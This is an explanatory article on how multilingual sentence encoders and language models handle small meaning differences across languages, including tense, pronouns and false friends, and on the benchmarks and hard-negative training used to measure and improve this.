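# How multilingual language models miss small differences in meaning across languages and are misled by machine-translated inputs

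## How multilingual models compare meaning across languages, and how they are tested

A multilingual language model is trained on text in many languages and used in all of them. Developers use such models to find a French document for a German query, or to run a classifier in a language that has no labelled training data. Both uses depend on the model distinguishing texts that mean the same thing from texts that don't. Current models do this well when the texts differ in topic, but less reliably when they differ only in a detail, such as a tense, a pronoun, a weekday or a word with a second sense. Researchers have also found that text produced with machine translation, such as sentences that mix several languages, can cause these models to make errors that a multilingual reader would not make.

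The models are either encoders or large language models (LLMs). Multilingual encoders such as XLM-R, mBERT and LaBSE turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and do not generate text. An LLM generates an answer to a prompt.

### One vector space for many languages

An encoder built for comparing sentences represents each sentence as a single vector, called its sentence embedding. It is trained to place a sentence close to its translations and far from all other sentences. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) surveys different ways of doing this. LASER's developers trained a translation system, then discarded the half that writes the translation. Multilingual Sentence-BERT learns to give a non-English sentence the vector that an English-only "teacher" model gives its English counterpart. LaBSE learns to rank a sentence's true translation above other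 sentences. If those other sentences are random, recognising the topic is usually enough to rank the translation first. This is one reason why newer encoders such as OmniSONAR, presented in *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), also train on hard negatives, which are wrong candidates made to look very similar to the right one.

The usual score for closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

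cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

An encoder might give the English sentence "The committee approved the budget on Monday" the vector (4, 3). The numbers are invented, and real embeddings are far longer (OmniSONAR's have 1,024 coordinates), but the arithmetic is the same. Three German sentences are candidate translations.

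| German candidate | Invented vector | Cosine with (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Der Ausschuss billigte am Montag den Haushalt" (correct) | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.960 |
| "Der Ausschuss billigte am Dienstag den Haushalt" (Tuesday, not Monday) | (12, 5) | 63/65 = 0.969 |
| "Die Katze schläft auf dem Sofa" (the cat is sleeping on the sofa) | (0, 5) | 15/25 = 0.600 |

For the correct translation, the products are 4 × 3 and 3 × 4, which add up to 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. This is 0.36 higher than the score for the cat sentence, so the encoder passes if that is the only rival. But it is 0.009 lower than the score for the Tuesday sentence, so the encoder fails when that is the rival, even though its vectors haven't changed. On a benchmark whose wrong candidates were all like the cat sentence, this encoder would get every item right. Contrastive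 accuracy is the share of items in which a model scores the right candidate above the wrong one; with two candidates, guessing gives 50%.

Encoders that are good at matching translations can still miss small differences in meaning. In one standard test, xsim, an encoder must find the English translation of each foreign sentence in a collection that exists in about 200 languages. By 2023, error rates had fallen to 0% for many language pairs. *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) therefore added altered copies of the English sentences to the pool, with changes such as "good shape" to "bad shape", 88% to 98%, or one person's name to another's. When Janeiro and colleagues ran both tests on 80 languages, error rates rose from 1.1% on xsim to 16.6% on xSIM++ for LaBSE, from 0.3% to 22.3% for multilingual E5-large, and from 0.1% to 3.0% for OmniSONAR.

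Some of that rise comes from the larger pool of candidates. The altered copies enlarge the pool about 44-fold, from 997 candidates to roughly 44,000 in the development set, which gives a model more chances to choose wrongly. But pool size does not easily explain why E5-large does better than LaBSE on the ordinary test and worse on the altered one.

A cosine score is also hard to interpret on its own, because sentence vectors tend to crowd into one part of the space. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore advise dividing out the average similarity. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured a Spanish–English sentence similarity of about 0.98 in XLM-R before doing anything to improve it. The important comparison is whether the right candidate scores higher than the wrong one, and the gap can be tiny.

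### Reading both texts at once

To compare two sentences with an LLM, the user puts both into one prompt and asks whether they mean the same thing. The model can then compare "Monday" with "Dienstag" directly, whereas an encoder that embeds each sentence separately must store the weekday in the vector before the sentences are compared. The LLM approach requires more computation. Chen and colleagues searched for translations among about 3.7 billion English sentences, which is feasible with stored vectors but not if a model has to read every pair.

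How LLMs connect languages internally is less settled. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model answered in the language of the question. This fits a picture that several groups have proposed and that *When Meanings Meet* (2026) sums up in three stages. In this picture, a model converts the input language into shared concepts, works on those concepts, and then converts the result into the target language.

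Some researchers go further and suggest that the shared stage is English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, give reason for caution. They applied several methods of detecting an "internal language" to the same hidden states, and the methods disagreed. Converting a middle layer directly into words showed a strong lean towards English, while checking which language's typical region the hidden state lay in showed a weaker one. We can't infer much about fine detail from either result, or from Anthropic's, because a model could have a shared concept of smallness and still lose a tense or a pronoun when it processes the input.

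### Zero-shot transfer and XNLI

Much of the evidence that models understand many languages comes from zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which a researcher trains a model on a task in one language, usually English, and tests it in others with no further training. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) explain in *XNLI* that this can work because a classifier trained on English sentence vectors will also classify French ones, provided that the French vectors lie close enough to those of their English translations.

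Hämmerl and colleagues point out that transfer can succeed even where full vectors match poorly, because the classifier needs only the features that matter for its task. Veitsman and colleagues tested how closeness relates to transfer by training XLM-R to bring translations closer together and measuring transfer from English to nine languages. When they then trained the whole model on sentence classification, accuracy changed by between −0.04 and +0.01 from its starting value of 0.88. When they froze the encoder and trained only the final layer, the changes ran from −0.20 to +0.15, depending mostly on the alignment method. Better similarity and retrieval scores did not reliably predict better transfer, so a model's result on one kind of test is weak evidence about its result on the other.

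The best-known transfer test is XNLI, which uses natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave." In a Russian item, the premise means "We have been doing this for 85 years" and the hypothesis means "We have only just started doing this", which is a contradiction. In a German item, the premise describes the poorest area during the Depression and the hypothesis is that the Depression lasted more than ten years, which the premise neither supports nor rules out.

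Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 such items in English and hired translators to put them into fourteen other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, and the translated items kept their English labels. In 2018 the best encoder in the study scored 73.7% in English, 67.7% in French and 55.7% in Swahili. Scores have risen a good deal since, but a gap remains. *mmBERT* (2025) reports that its encoder scores 85.9% in English and 71.1% in Hindi. Its average over the nine non-English languages tested is 76.8%, so the transfer gap, the difference between the training language and the average of the others, is about nine points. *ModernELECTRA* (November 2026) still uses XNLI to compare small encoders fine-tuned on English.

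In each XNLI item, the premise and hypothesis are in the same language. Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, call such tests "monolingual at the example level". A high score on the French items shows that a model can apply a skill learned in English to French, but it does not show that the model can detect differences in meaning between a French sentence and an English one. The dataset could be used to test this, since any premise can be paired with its hypothesis in another language, giving more than 1.5 million combinations, but Conneau and colleagues did not pursue this use.

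Part of any XNLI score may also come from spotting a telltale word without comparing the two sentences. In all fifteen languages, words for "no", "not" or "never" are among the strongest hints of a contradiction. XNLI inherits this weakness from the English dataset it extends, on which an earlier system that saw only one of the two sentences reached 53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

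### Three roles of machine translation

Researchers use machine translation to create tests, to produce material for attacks, and as a step in answering. The same experiment may use it in more than one of these ways, and a translation error means something different in each.

Machine translation can replace the human translators whom Conneau and colleagues hired to produce tests. Tan and Joty used it to translate the English XNLI test set into eighteen more languages, which would have been expensive to do by hand. If the system mistranslates a sentence, the test question is faulty, and the model may lose marks for a correct answer.

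Tan and Joty also used translation to build adversarial inputs, which are built or selected to make a model fail, though people still understand them correctly. Their phrase-level method translates an English sentence into several languages, matches the translated phrases to the English ones, and replaces some of the English phrases with their translations. The resulting sentence is code-mixed, meaning it uses two or more languages. The translation system only supplies the phrases, and the attack targets the model that has to interpret the mixed sentence.

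Translation can also be a processing step, in which the input is translated into English before the model answers. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found that this beat their multilingual encoders by 2.7 points for French and about six for Swahili. It still helps for some languages. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared asking an LLM multiple-choice exam questions in their original language with translating them into English first. Translating first raised accuracy by 5.5 points for Swahili, 7.4 for Sinhala and 18.8 for Yoruba, but changed it by less than one point for Chinese, Spanish and German.

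Translating a question into English first can also remove a detail needed to answer it. In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy on questions tied to a local culture was about 8% lower with English translations than with the original wording. Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, found a similar loss at the level of single words. Their test asks an encoder to pick the correct German or French translation from among near-copies with a changed meaning. LaBSE chose correctly in 94.4% of cases when it compared the two languages directly, and in 91.8% when both sentences were first translated into English. The researchers read the 279 items that LaBSE got wrong only after translation. In most of them, a specific German or French term had become a broader English word, which made the correct and incorrect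 sentences more alike. However, translating first improved one weaker encoder's accuracy by 3.7 points.

### Three questions to ask of any failure

A monolingual control is a cross-lingual test repeated within one language. If a model confuses Monday with Tuesday just as often when both sentences are in German, the confusion is not caused by comparing across languages.

In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) tested six open LLMs on premise-hypothesis pairs written in the same language or in two different ones. They generated the pairs from logical templates, machine-translated them from English into five languages, and prompted each model to label them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Mixing languages did not consistently lower accuracy, and sometimes raised it. Gemma-7B's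 accuracy was 17.0% on all-English pairs and 32.9% on pairs with an English premise and a Hindi hypothesis.

Gemma's score rose only to about 33%, which is what guessing among three equally common labels would give. Since only an exact match with the label counted as correct, the form of its answers may have affected its score. The strongest model, Fanar-9B, scored 65.1% in English and from about 41% to 67% on mixed pairs. The control is the right design, but most of these models were too weak at the task for it to show much.

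A model's accuracy on mixed-language input can depend heavily on whether the foreign phrases were chosen at random or selected to make the model fail. In Tan and Joty's tests, the larger version of XLM-R averaged 79.85% on ordinary XNLI items and 75.04% when foreign phrases were swapped in at random. Accuracy fell to 8.18% when an algorithm tried out swaps and kept the most harmful ones. The random figure is the better guide to how often mixed phrases of this kind cause errors when nobody intends them to. The 8.18% figure shows how poorly the model can perform when somebody does, and Tan and Joty present it as something like a lower bound on how the model would handle real code-mixed text.

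If a translation changes the meaning of a test item but the label stays the same, an answer marked wrong may be right. Conneau and colleagues found an XNLI item in which the English premise described someone as standing and the hypothesis described them as upright, which is an entailment. The Chinese version changed "upright" to "sitting upright", which contradicts the premise, but the label was still entailment. They judged such cases rare. As a check, two bilingual annotators labelled 100 items each in English and in French, without seeing the English source of the French ones. They recovered the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This is somewhat reassuring, but samples of this size could miss a loss of several points, and the annotators did not check Chinese, the language in which the error was found.

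## Telling a correct translation from one with a single error

The English budget sentence and its two German translations, one with Monday and one with Tuesday, form one item of a contrastive test. The translations differ only in the day, so a failure can be traced to that detail.

PAWS-X, which a Google team released in 2019, consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Translators put its English test pairs into six other languages. Like XNLI, though, it doesn't test whether a model can compare meaning across languages, because both sentences of a pair are in the same language. ACES, which Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou published in 2022, does work across languages and contrasts correct translations with incorrect ones for 68 linguistic phenomena. They used it to test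 metrics, the programs that score machine translations. Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, applied the method to general-purpose encoders and sorted the results by type of error.

### Fifteen kinds of error in Greek

Kalogeros and colleagues started with 1,212 English sentences and their professional Greek translations in FLORES+, a collection of informational prose from Wikimedia sites. Two translation experts wrote altered versions of the Greek, each with one intended error, and both experts had to approve every version. The resulting 1,850 items cover fifteen error types. The experts had doubts about 18 of the original translations but left them unchanged.

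The team ran five encoders in August 2026: BGE-M3, the large version of Multilingual E5, Multilingual MPNet, LaBSE and Jina Embeddings v3. Each encoder E turned the English source s, the correct translation t⁺ and the faulty one t⁻ into vectors. The contrastive margin is the difference between two cosine similarities:

Δ = cos(E(s), E(t⁺)) − cos(E(s), E(t⁻))

A positive margin means that the encoder passed the item. The margin for the invented budget vectors is −0.009, so the encoder would fail that item. Differences of 10⁻⁷ or less were treated as ties, which counted as failures.

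BGE-M3 had the highest average score, at 89.30%, followed by MPNet (88.05%), LaBSE and Jina (both 87.73%), and E5 (81.35%). Scores differed widely between error types. The last column of the table gives the scores of COMETKiwi, a model trained to judge translations.

| Error type | Items | Five encoders, lowest to highest (%) | COMETKiwi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150 | 97–99 | 89 |
| Named entity | 150 | 93–99 | 99 |
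| Date and time | 75 | 93–100 | 72 |
| Added detail | 150 | 91–97 | 100 |
| Negation | 150 | 90–95 | 99 |
| Terminology | 75 | 89–97 | 93 |
| Added false statement | 150 | 85–100 | 99 |
| Omission | 150 | 81–93 | 99 |
| Antonym | 150 | 80–92 | 96 |
| Modality (may, must) | 150 | 79–96 | 98 |
| Unit and currency | 50 | 76–86 | 90 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 150 | 69–88 | 99 |
| Discourse connective (because, although) | 75 | 48–99 | 93 |
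| Tense and aspect | 150 | 47–71 | 83 |
| Pronoun and coreference | 75 | 40–61 | 89 |

The encoders rarely missed a wrong name, number or date, but they did much worse on tense and pronouns. Those two error types make up 12% of the items but 42% of the failures for BGE-M3, the best of the five.

The amount of changed text does not explain the pattern. A wrong number and a wrong connective can each be a single word, yet every encoder caught at least 96% of the number errors, while E5 caught 48% of the connective errors and LaBSE caught 99%. Kalogeros and colleagues suggest that LaBSE's training on translation pairs may help it preserve the relation between clauses, though they warn against concluding much from one category. However, LaBSE missed about 15% of the items with a whole false statement added, while the other four encoders missed almost none.

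Some of these errors move a vector very little. BGE-M3's average margin is 0.0696 for names but 0.0013 for pronouns, and LaBSE's are 0.0560 and 0.0001. Margins are comparable only within one encoder, because encoders spread their scores differently. For example, MPNet has the largest average margin of the five (0.0387), but BGE-M3, with 0.0271, ranks more items correctly.

### Which scores differ from guessing

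Some of these categories are small enough that guessing could give a score some distance from 50% by chance. With two candidates, the standard error of a guesser's score on n items is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For 75 items that is 0.058, so a guesser would score between 39% and 61% about 95% of the time. For 150 items the range is 42% to 58%.

By this measure, none of the five encoders clearly beats guessing on pronouns. BGE-M3 got 46 of 75 right, which is at the very edge of the range. Guessing would give a score at least that far from half, in either direction, about 6% of the time. LaBSE's 40% doesn't show that it favours the wrong pronoun either. On tense and aspect, only E5, at 47%, can't be distinguished from guessing. The other four scored between 61% and 71%, so they pick up some of the difference. E5's 48% on connectives brings the total to seven chance-level scores out of 75.

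An encoder that scores at chance may not be guessing. One whose true accuracy on pronouns was 60% would score within the 39–61% range more than half the time. Telling weak sensitivity from none would take several hundred pronoun items.

The overall ranking is also uncertain. If the 1,850 items were independent, a score of 89% would have a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way, and BGE-M3 leads MPNet by only 1.25. The items are not fully independent, because the experts altered some sentences in several ways. Kalogeros and colleagues therefore recommend that any future significance test resample whole source sentences instead of single items. E5's deficit of more than six points is too large for either problem to explain.

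The hardest categories may also include altered translations that are acceptable renderings of the English source. The experts checked that each altered version differed in meaning from the Greek reference, but the encoder compares it with the English, which may leave open what the Greek has to specify. For instance, Greek verbs distinguish a completed action from an ongoing one, while the English "wrote" can correspond to either. If two candidates differed only in this way, both could be correct translations. The same could happen when a pronoun's gender depends on an earlier sentence.

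### A model that reads both sentences

COMETKiwi's scores suggest that most of the items can be answered. COMETKiwi is a quality-estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is from the source and the candidate, without a reference translation. It processes the two sentences together, so it can match a Greek verb directly to its English counterpart.

It ranked 1,748 of the 1,850 pairs correctly, or 94.49%. It got 67 of the 75 pronoun items right, which is strong evidence that most of those items have a right answer. On reversed roles it scored 99%, compared with 88% for the best encoder.

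COMETKiwi could also have scored the professional original higher without comparing meanings, if the altered Greek was often slightly less natural. The model was trained on human ratings of translations, and raters mark down awkward sentences. The experts required only that the altered versions be "sufficiently fluent and natural". Scoring the Greek sentences with the English hidden would show how much fluency contributes, but the study has no such test.

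COMETKiwi is weak on dates and times. It caught 72% of these errors, while the worst encoder caught 93%. It also caught 89% of number errors, fewer than any of the five encoders. This may be partly because a sentence with the wrong year is as fluent as one with the right year. Missing these errors can have serious consequences, since a wrong date in an appointment letter does more harm than a clumsy verb. Kalogeros and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of score and plan to train a classifier on them. They did not test an LLM with both sentences in its prompt, so their results provide little evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do if asked which translation is right.

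### How much of the weakness comes from crossing languages

The Greek study has no monolingual control. It compares only English sentences with Greek ones, so the failures on tense could come from crossing languages or from vectors that barely encode tense in any language. A fair control would need a second correct Greek wording of each sentence to use as the source, because if the source were identical to the correct candidate, that candidate would always score 1.

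Michail and colleagues' German–French test, Cross-Lingual Semantic Discrimination, provides partial evidence of whether encoders can tell a correct translation from one with an error. For each pair of translated news sentences, GPT-4 wrote four distractors, which are near-copies of the true translation with a changed meaning. The encoder has to rank the true translation above all four. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

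LaBSE chose the correct translation for 94.43% of these items, even though each had four incorrect options and those in the Greek test had only one. Its Greek score rises to only 91.4% without the tense and pronoun categories, so they don't account for the whole difference. Either GPT-4's changes were easier to detect than the experts', or German and French are an easier pair for LaBSE than English and Greek.

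To see what crossing languages adds, Michail and colleagues compared how much the distractors' changes lowered the similarity score within one language and across two. The correlations between the two sets of drops ranged from 0.71 to 0.93, which means they share about 50% to 86% of their variation. A change that hardly affects the score within one language therefore tends to hardly affect it across languages, so much of the weakness is already present within a single language.

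A correlation doesn't measure how much of the effect remains across languages. If every change had half the effect across languages that it had within one, the correlation would be 1, but the encoder would still make more mistakes across languages, because even a correct translation differs a little from its source in emphasis and word choice. That difference also lowers the correct translation's score, and can outweigh a small effect from the error.

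The experiment that translated both sentences into English before comparing them suggests that part of the difficulty is cross-lingual, at least for some encoders. Translation lowered LaBSE's score by 2.6 points but raised that of the smaller Multilingual E5-base from 87.07% to 90.81%, shrinking the gap between them from 7.4 points to 1.0. Translation adds no information that the original sentences lacked, so E5-base must have been losing information in the direct comparison that it kept when both sentences were in English.

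LaBSE had less to gain, and most of the 279 items it lost had broader English wording. For example, German *Cousine* and French *cousine* both mean a female cousin. If a distractor changes her to a male cousin, French and German use different words, but English uses "cousin" for both, so the encoder may have to choose between two identical sentences.

These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. In the version published that November, Michail and colleagues also concluded that encoders tuned for retrieval benefit from going through English, while encoders built to match translations do best when comparing the two languages directly.

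### The same English errors in 275 languages

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from the same group, helps separate the difficulty of an error from the difficulty of a language. It puts the errors on the English side. A program converts an English sentence into a graph of its meaning (who does what to whom, what is negated), changes one thing in the graph, and generates a new English sentence from it. For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" becomes "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An encoder then receives the unaltered sentence in another language, such as the Sursilvan variety of Romansh, and has to score the original English above the altered version.

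The errors are of four kinds: adding a negation, swapping the participants' roles, substituting an antonym, and replacing a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". The English sentences are the same for every language, so a difference in accuracy between two languages must come from how well the encoder represents each language or links it to English, not from harder errors.

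Accuracy differs widely between languages and tends to be higher for those with more training data. For languages in CC-100, a web collection used to train XLM-R, the rank correlation between the amount of text and average accuracy was 0.77 on the FLORES sentences. Accuracy was also lower for languages whose words the XLM-R tokenizer breaks into many pieces. On the Romansh varieties, most encoders scored 10–20% below their own average. ALEE has no Romansh–Romansh comparison, so it cannot show whether an encoder that fails on Romansh has trouble with Romansh itself or with linking it to English.

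Length also affects accuracy. On one of the three text collections, the average fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though the program still changed only one sentence. In a paragraph, one vector has to represent more material, so a single altered detail makes up less of it. Work on comparing language versions of government web pages marks differences token by token instead.

The newest and largest encoders were not the best. LaBSE averaged 87.9% over the three collections, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is built on an LLM and has about seventeen times as many parameters, averaged 80.1%. Size did help within the Qwen3 family, where the 0.6-billion-parameter version reached only 69.1%.

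ALEE's absolute scores probably overstate how well the encoders detect small changes in meaning. Its altered sentences are machine-generated, so they tend to differ from the human-written original in more than the intended change. In one published example, an original about an effect that "would be caused by tidal forces" between two galaxies becomes a sentence in which a tide looks at effects and a team forces dark matter to darken. Michail, Psychias and colleagues regard this as a valid test item, and it is valid in that its meaning is wrong, but an encoder could reject it without noticing the swapped roles. LaBSE's results are consistent with this explanation. It averaged 90.3% on ALEE's role swaps across some 200 languages, many of them low-resource, but scored 69.3% on the role reversals that the two experts wrote in Greek. The comparison would be fairer if the correct candidate were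 also generated, using the unedited graph.

The graphs also leave out grammatical tense, so ALEE has no items on tense, where Kalogeros and colleagues found some of the worst results.

### Why training leaves near-copies close together

The likeliest cause is the way developers train these encoders. In contrastive training, the encoder processes a batch of translation pairs. For a source sentence x with the translation y, a standard form of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

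L = −log [ e^(τ·cos(x, y)) / ( e^(τ·cos(x, y)) + Σ e^(τ·cos(x, n)) ) ]

The sum runs over the wrong sentences n, usually the translations of other sentences in the batch. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. Janeiro and colleagues set it to 100 for OmniSONAR.

In the budget example, the correct German sentence had a cosine of 0.960 and the sentence about the cat had 0.600. If the cat sentence is the only rival, its term in the loss is smaller than the correct sentence's by a factor of e³⁶, and the loss is zero to fifteen decimal places. Training then has nothing left to correct, even though the encoder scores the Tuesday sentence higher than the correct one. Adding the Tuesday sentence, with its cosine of 0.969, to the batch raises the loss to more than 1.2. To reduce that loss, training has to change the encoder's vectors so that the wrong weekday lowers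 a sentence's score.

Random batches seldom contain near-copies of the correct translation, and developers take steps to keep them out. If two sentences in a batch happen to mean the same thing, training pushes a correct translation away from its source. To prevent this, Janeiro and colleagues used an older encoder, SONAR, to discard any negative whose similarity to the source was at least half that of the true translation. This filter removes accidental paraphrases, but also any sentence that differs from the translation only in a weekday or a tense.

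Alignment, the degree to which a model places equivalent texts close together, can be weak or strong. In the usual definition, given in a survey by Hämmerl and colleagues, weak alignment requires only that the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence in the *other* language be its translation. Strong alignment requires the translation to be closer than everything else in *either* language. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) gives the example of the French word "rapide". Under weak alignment, "fast" is closer to "rapide" than "slow" or "cucumber" is, but the French "lent" (slow) may be closer still, which strong alignment does not allow.

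For the budget sentence, strong alignment would require the English "approved on Monday" to lie closer to its German translation than to the English "approved on Tuesday". This is hard because the two English sentences differ by only one word. The three tests above don't check for this, because both candidates in each test are in the same language. They test weak alignment, with difficult candidates.

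Whether an encoder learns weak or strong alignment depends on the wrong sentences, or negatives, in its training. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, took negatives only from the target language to enforce weak alignment and from both languages to enforce strong alignment. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) reports that strong alignment correlates more closely than weak alignment with successful transfer between languages.

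Researchers use the terms "strongly aligned" and "weakly aligned" inconsistently. Veitsman and colleagues call an encoder strongly aligned if, with high probability, texts with the same meaning score higher than texts with different meanings by at least a fixed margin. They call it weakly aligned if its similarity scores rise with the degree of relatedness. Unlike the other definitions, their definition of strong alignment makes explicit that the result depends on which non-matching texts are used. An encoder can meet the condition when the non-matching texts are random sentences but fail it when they are near-copies.

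### Training on near-copies

If random negatives leave details out of the vector, one remedy is to add hard negatives, here sentences that differ from the correct translation only in details. Janeiro and colleagues took the idea from the altered English sentences of xSIM++. They had Llama 3.3 70B write altered versions of the English translations in their training data, and used five for each source sentence. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", the model wrote "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and "She was carrying a special mission unit", among others. Work on telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones also uses hard negatives.

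Janeiro and colleagues gave the altered sentences their own loss term. In ordinary training, they lowered the true translation's score by a small margin, so that it had to score clearly higher than the other sentences. This helped against random sentences but hurt against altered ones, perhaps because a sentence with one changed word shouldn't be very far from the true translation. They therefore kept the margin only in the loss for random sentences, then added the two losses with a weight of 0.8 on the one for altered sentences.

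They also measured what each ingredient contributed, in shorter training runs scored on about 200 languages:

| Training | Error on xsim (%) | Error on xSIM++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss with random negatives | 0.71 | 16.23 |
| plus a decoder that must write out the translation | 0.65 | 8.95 |
| plus hard negatives | 0.76 | 7.06 |

Hard negatives reduced the xSIM++ error by about a fifth but slightly raised the error on the ordinary test. The xSIM++ error had fallen more with the decoder, a second network that must produce the English translation word by word from the sentence vector alone. If the vector doesn't record whether the budget passed on Monday or on Tuesday, the decoder will often write the wrong day, and training penalises the encoder for it. This pushes the encoder to record every word of the sentence, including those that nobody thought to alter.

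Results for other encoders fit this reading. SONAR, which was also trained with a decoder but without contrastive negatives, has an xSIM++ error of 9.9% on the 80 languages covered by all the compared encoders, against 16.6% for LaBSE and 60.4% for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The smallest version of OmniSONAR, with 39 million parameters, was trained to reproduce the full model's vectors and has an error of 8.0%, about half that of the much larger LaBSE. An encoder's training objective seems to matter more here than its size.

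Earlier attempts with hard negatives were less successful. According to Janeiro and colleagues, LaBSE's developers reported that they did not help. (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, on the other hand, describe LaBSE as a model trained with them.)

A known problem is that some generated negatives mean nearly the same as the original sentence. For "Tonight will be long", the LLM wrote "Tonight will not be short". Each such item trains the encoder to push a correct paraphrase away from its source. *ALEE* uses a check that could catch some of these cases. It runs a natural language inference model on the original and altered sentences and discards the pair if each implies the other.

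Developers who collect negatives from existing text, instead of generating them, face the same risk and usually handle it by skipping the closest matches. *CLEAR* (2026), which trains encoders to find English passages for questions in other languages, takes its hard negatives from the candidates ranked 30th to 100th for each question, because the top few dozen may contain correct answers that nobody has labelled. This is sensible for retrieval, but the skipped candidates are the ones that would teach an encoder to notice a changed detail.

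It is still unknown how much OmniSONAR's training helps with tense and pronouns. Its low error rate on xSIM++ doesn't answer this, because xSIM++ tests reversed meanings, names and numbers, and general-purpose encoders in the Greek study already caught most errors of those kinds. The training negatives include changed tenses, but each one in the published examples comes with a second change. For example, "It is carrying a normal mission unit" changes the adjective as well as the verb, so an encoder could learn to reject it from the adjective alone. Neither Kalogeros and colleagues nor Michail, Psychias and colleagues tested OmniSONAR. The Greek items and the scoring code are public, so testing OmniSONAR on the same items would take little work.

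## Words that look the same in two languages but mean different things

*Polisi* means "police" in Indonesian, which took its word from Dutch, and "policy" in Malay, which took its word from English. Words that look alike but differ in meaning are called false friends. True cognates, such as German *Arm* and English "arm", look alike and share a meaning. A model that judges words by their spelling will do well on true cognates but badly on false friends.

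### StingrayBench

*Thank You, Stingray* (Cahyawijaya, Zhang et al., 2024) introduces StingrayBench, which tests how LLMs handle true cognates and false friends. It has 259 items on true cognates and 446 on false friends, in four language pairs: English–German, Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog and Chinese–Japanese.

To make a false-friend item, a native speaker wrote an ordinary sentence. One example is the Indonesian for "This morning, I feel so happy", which uses *pagi* for "morning". A Tagalog speaker translated the sentence, then replaced *umaga*, the Tagalog word for "morning", with *pagi*, which means "stingray" in Tagalog. The result means roughly "Today's stingray, I feel happy".

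Each model did two tasks. In the first, it saw both sentences and chose the more appropriate one, or answered that both were appropriate. In the second, it saw a single sentence and answered yes or no to whether the word was used correctly. Random guessing would score 33% on the first task and 50% on the second.

The scoring starts from a model's accuracy in each language of the pair, a₁ and a₂, and combines them into a comprehension score and a bias score:

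C = √((a₁² + a₂²) / 2)

B = (θ − 45°) / 45°, where θ = arctan(a₂ / a₁)

A model with 90% accuracy in Indonesian and 30% in Malay would have a comprehension score of 0.67 and a bias of −0.59, where the minus sign means a lean towards the first language. The comprehension score overrates models that do much better in one language than the other. A model that is always right in one language and always wrong in the other scores 0.71, slightly more than a model with 70% accuracy in both.

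Several models, including GPT-4o mini and the 35-billion-parameter Aya-23, averaged 90% or more in comprehension of true cognates, but most models scored close to guessing on false friends. English–German was the easiest pair for several of the stronger models. Indonesian–Tagalog tended to be easier than Indonesian–Malay, although training collections usually contain less Tagalog than Malay. Larger models did no better on Indonesian–Malay. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest that this pair is hard because the two languages are too similar. This is plausible, since a model that can't distinguish Indonesian from Malay can't determine which meaning of *polisi* applies.

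The high scores on true cognates are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because the right answer for these items is always "both" in one task and "yes" in the other. A model that always gave these answers would score 100% on true cognates even if it didn't understand the words.

StingrayBench also lacks a control for general weakness in a language. One such control would replace *umaga* with the Tagalog word for "table", and a model that knows Tagalog should reject the resulting sentence. A model that accepted both this sentence and the one with the word for "stingray" would have a general problem with Tagalog rather than a specific problem with false friends.

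### When a model gives nearly the same answer to everything

BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, shows how a single score can mislead. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty, 2025) paired English words with Spanish, French or German ones and asked five open models whether the words in each pair had the same meaning. The pairs were cognates, non-cognates (translations with different spellings, like English "pot" and Spanish *olla*) and interlingual homographs, the paper's term for false friends, such as *gift*, which means "poison" in German.

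BLOOMZ classified 90% of the homographs correctly, far more than any other model, but only 21.9% of the cognates and 9.8% of the non-cognates. The correct answer is "different" for every homograph and "same" for every other pair, so BLOOMZ must have answered "different" for about 78% of the cognates and 90% of the non-cognates. It scored well on homographs because it answered "different" for most pairs, whether or not they were homographs.

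A simple correction is to subtract the rate at which a model answers "same" for homographs from its rate for cognates. A model that always answers "same", or never does, scores zero. The differences below use unrounded rates.

| Model | "Same" for cognates (%) | "Same" for homographs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 83 | 45 | 38 |
| Mistral | 99 | 63 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 | 94 | 71 | 23 |
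| Llama 3 | 95 | 75 | 19 |
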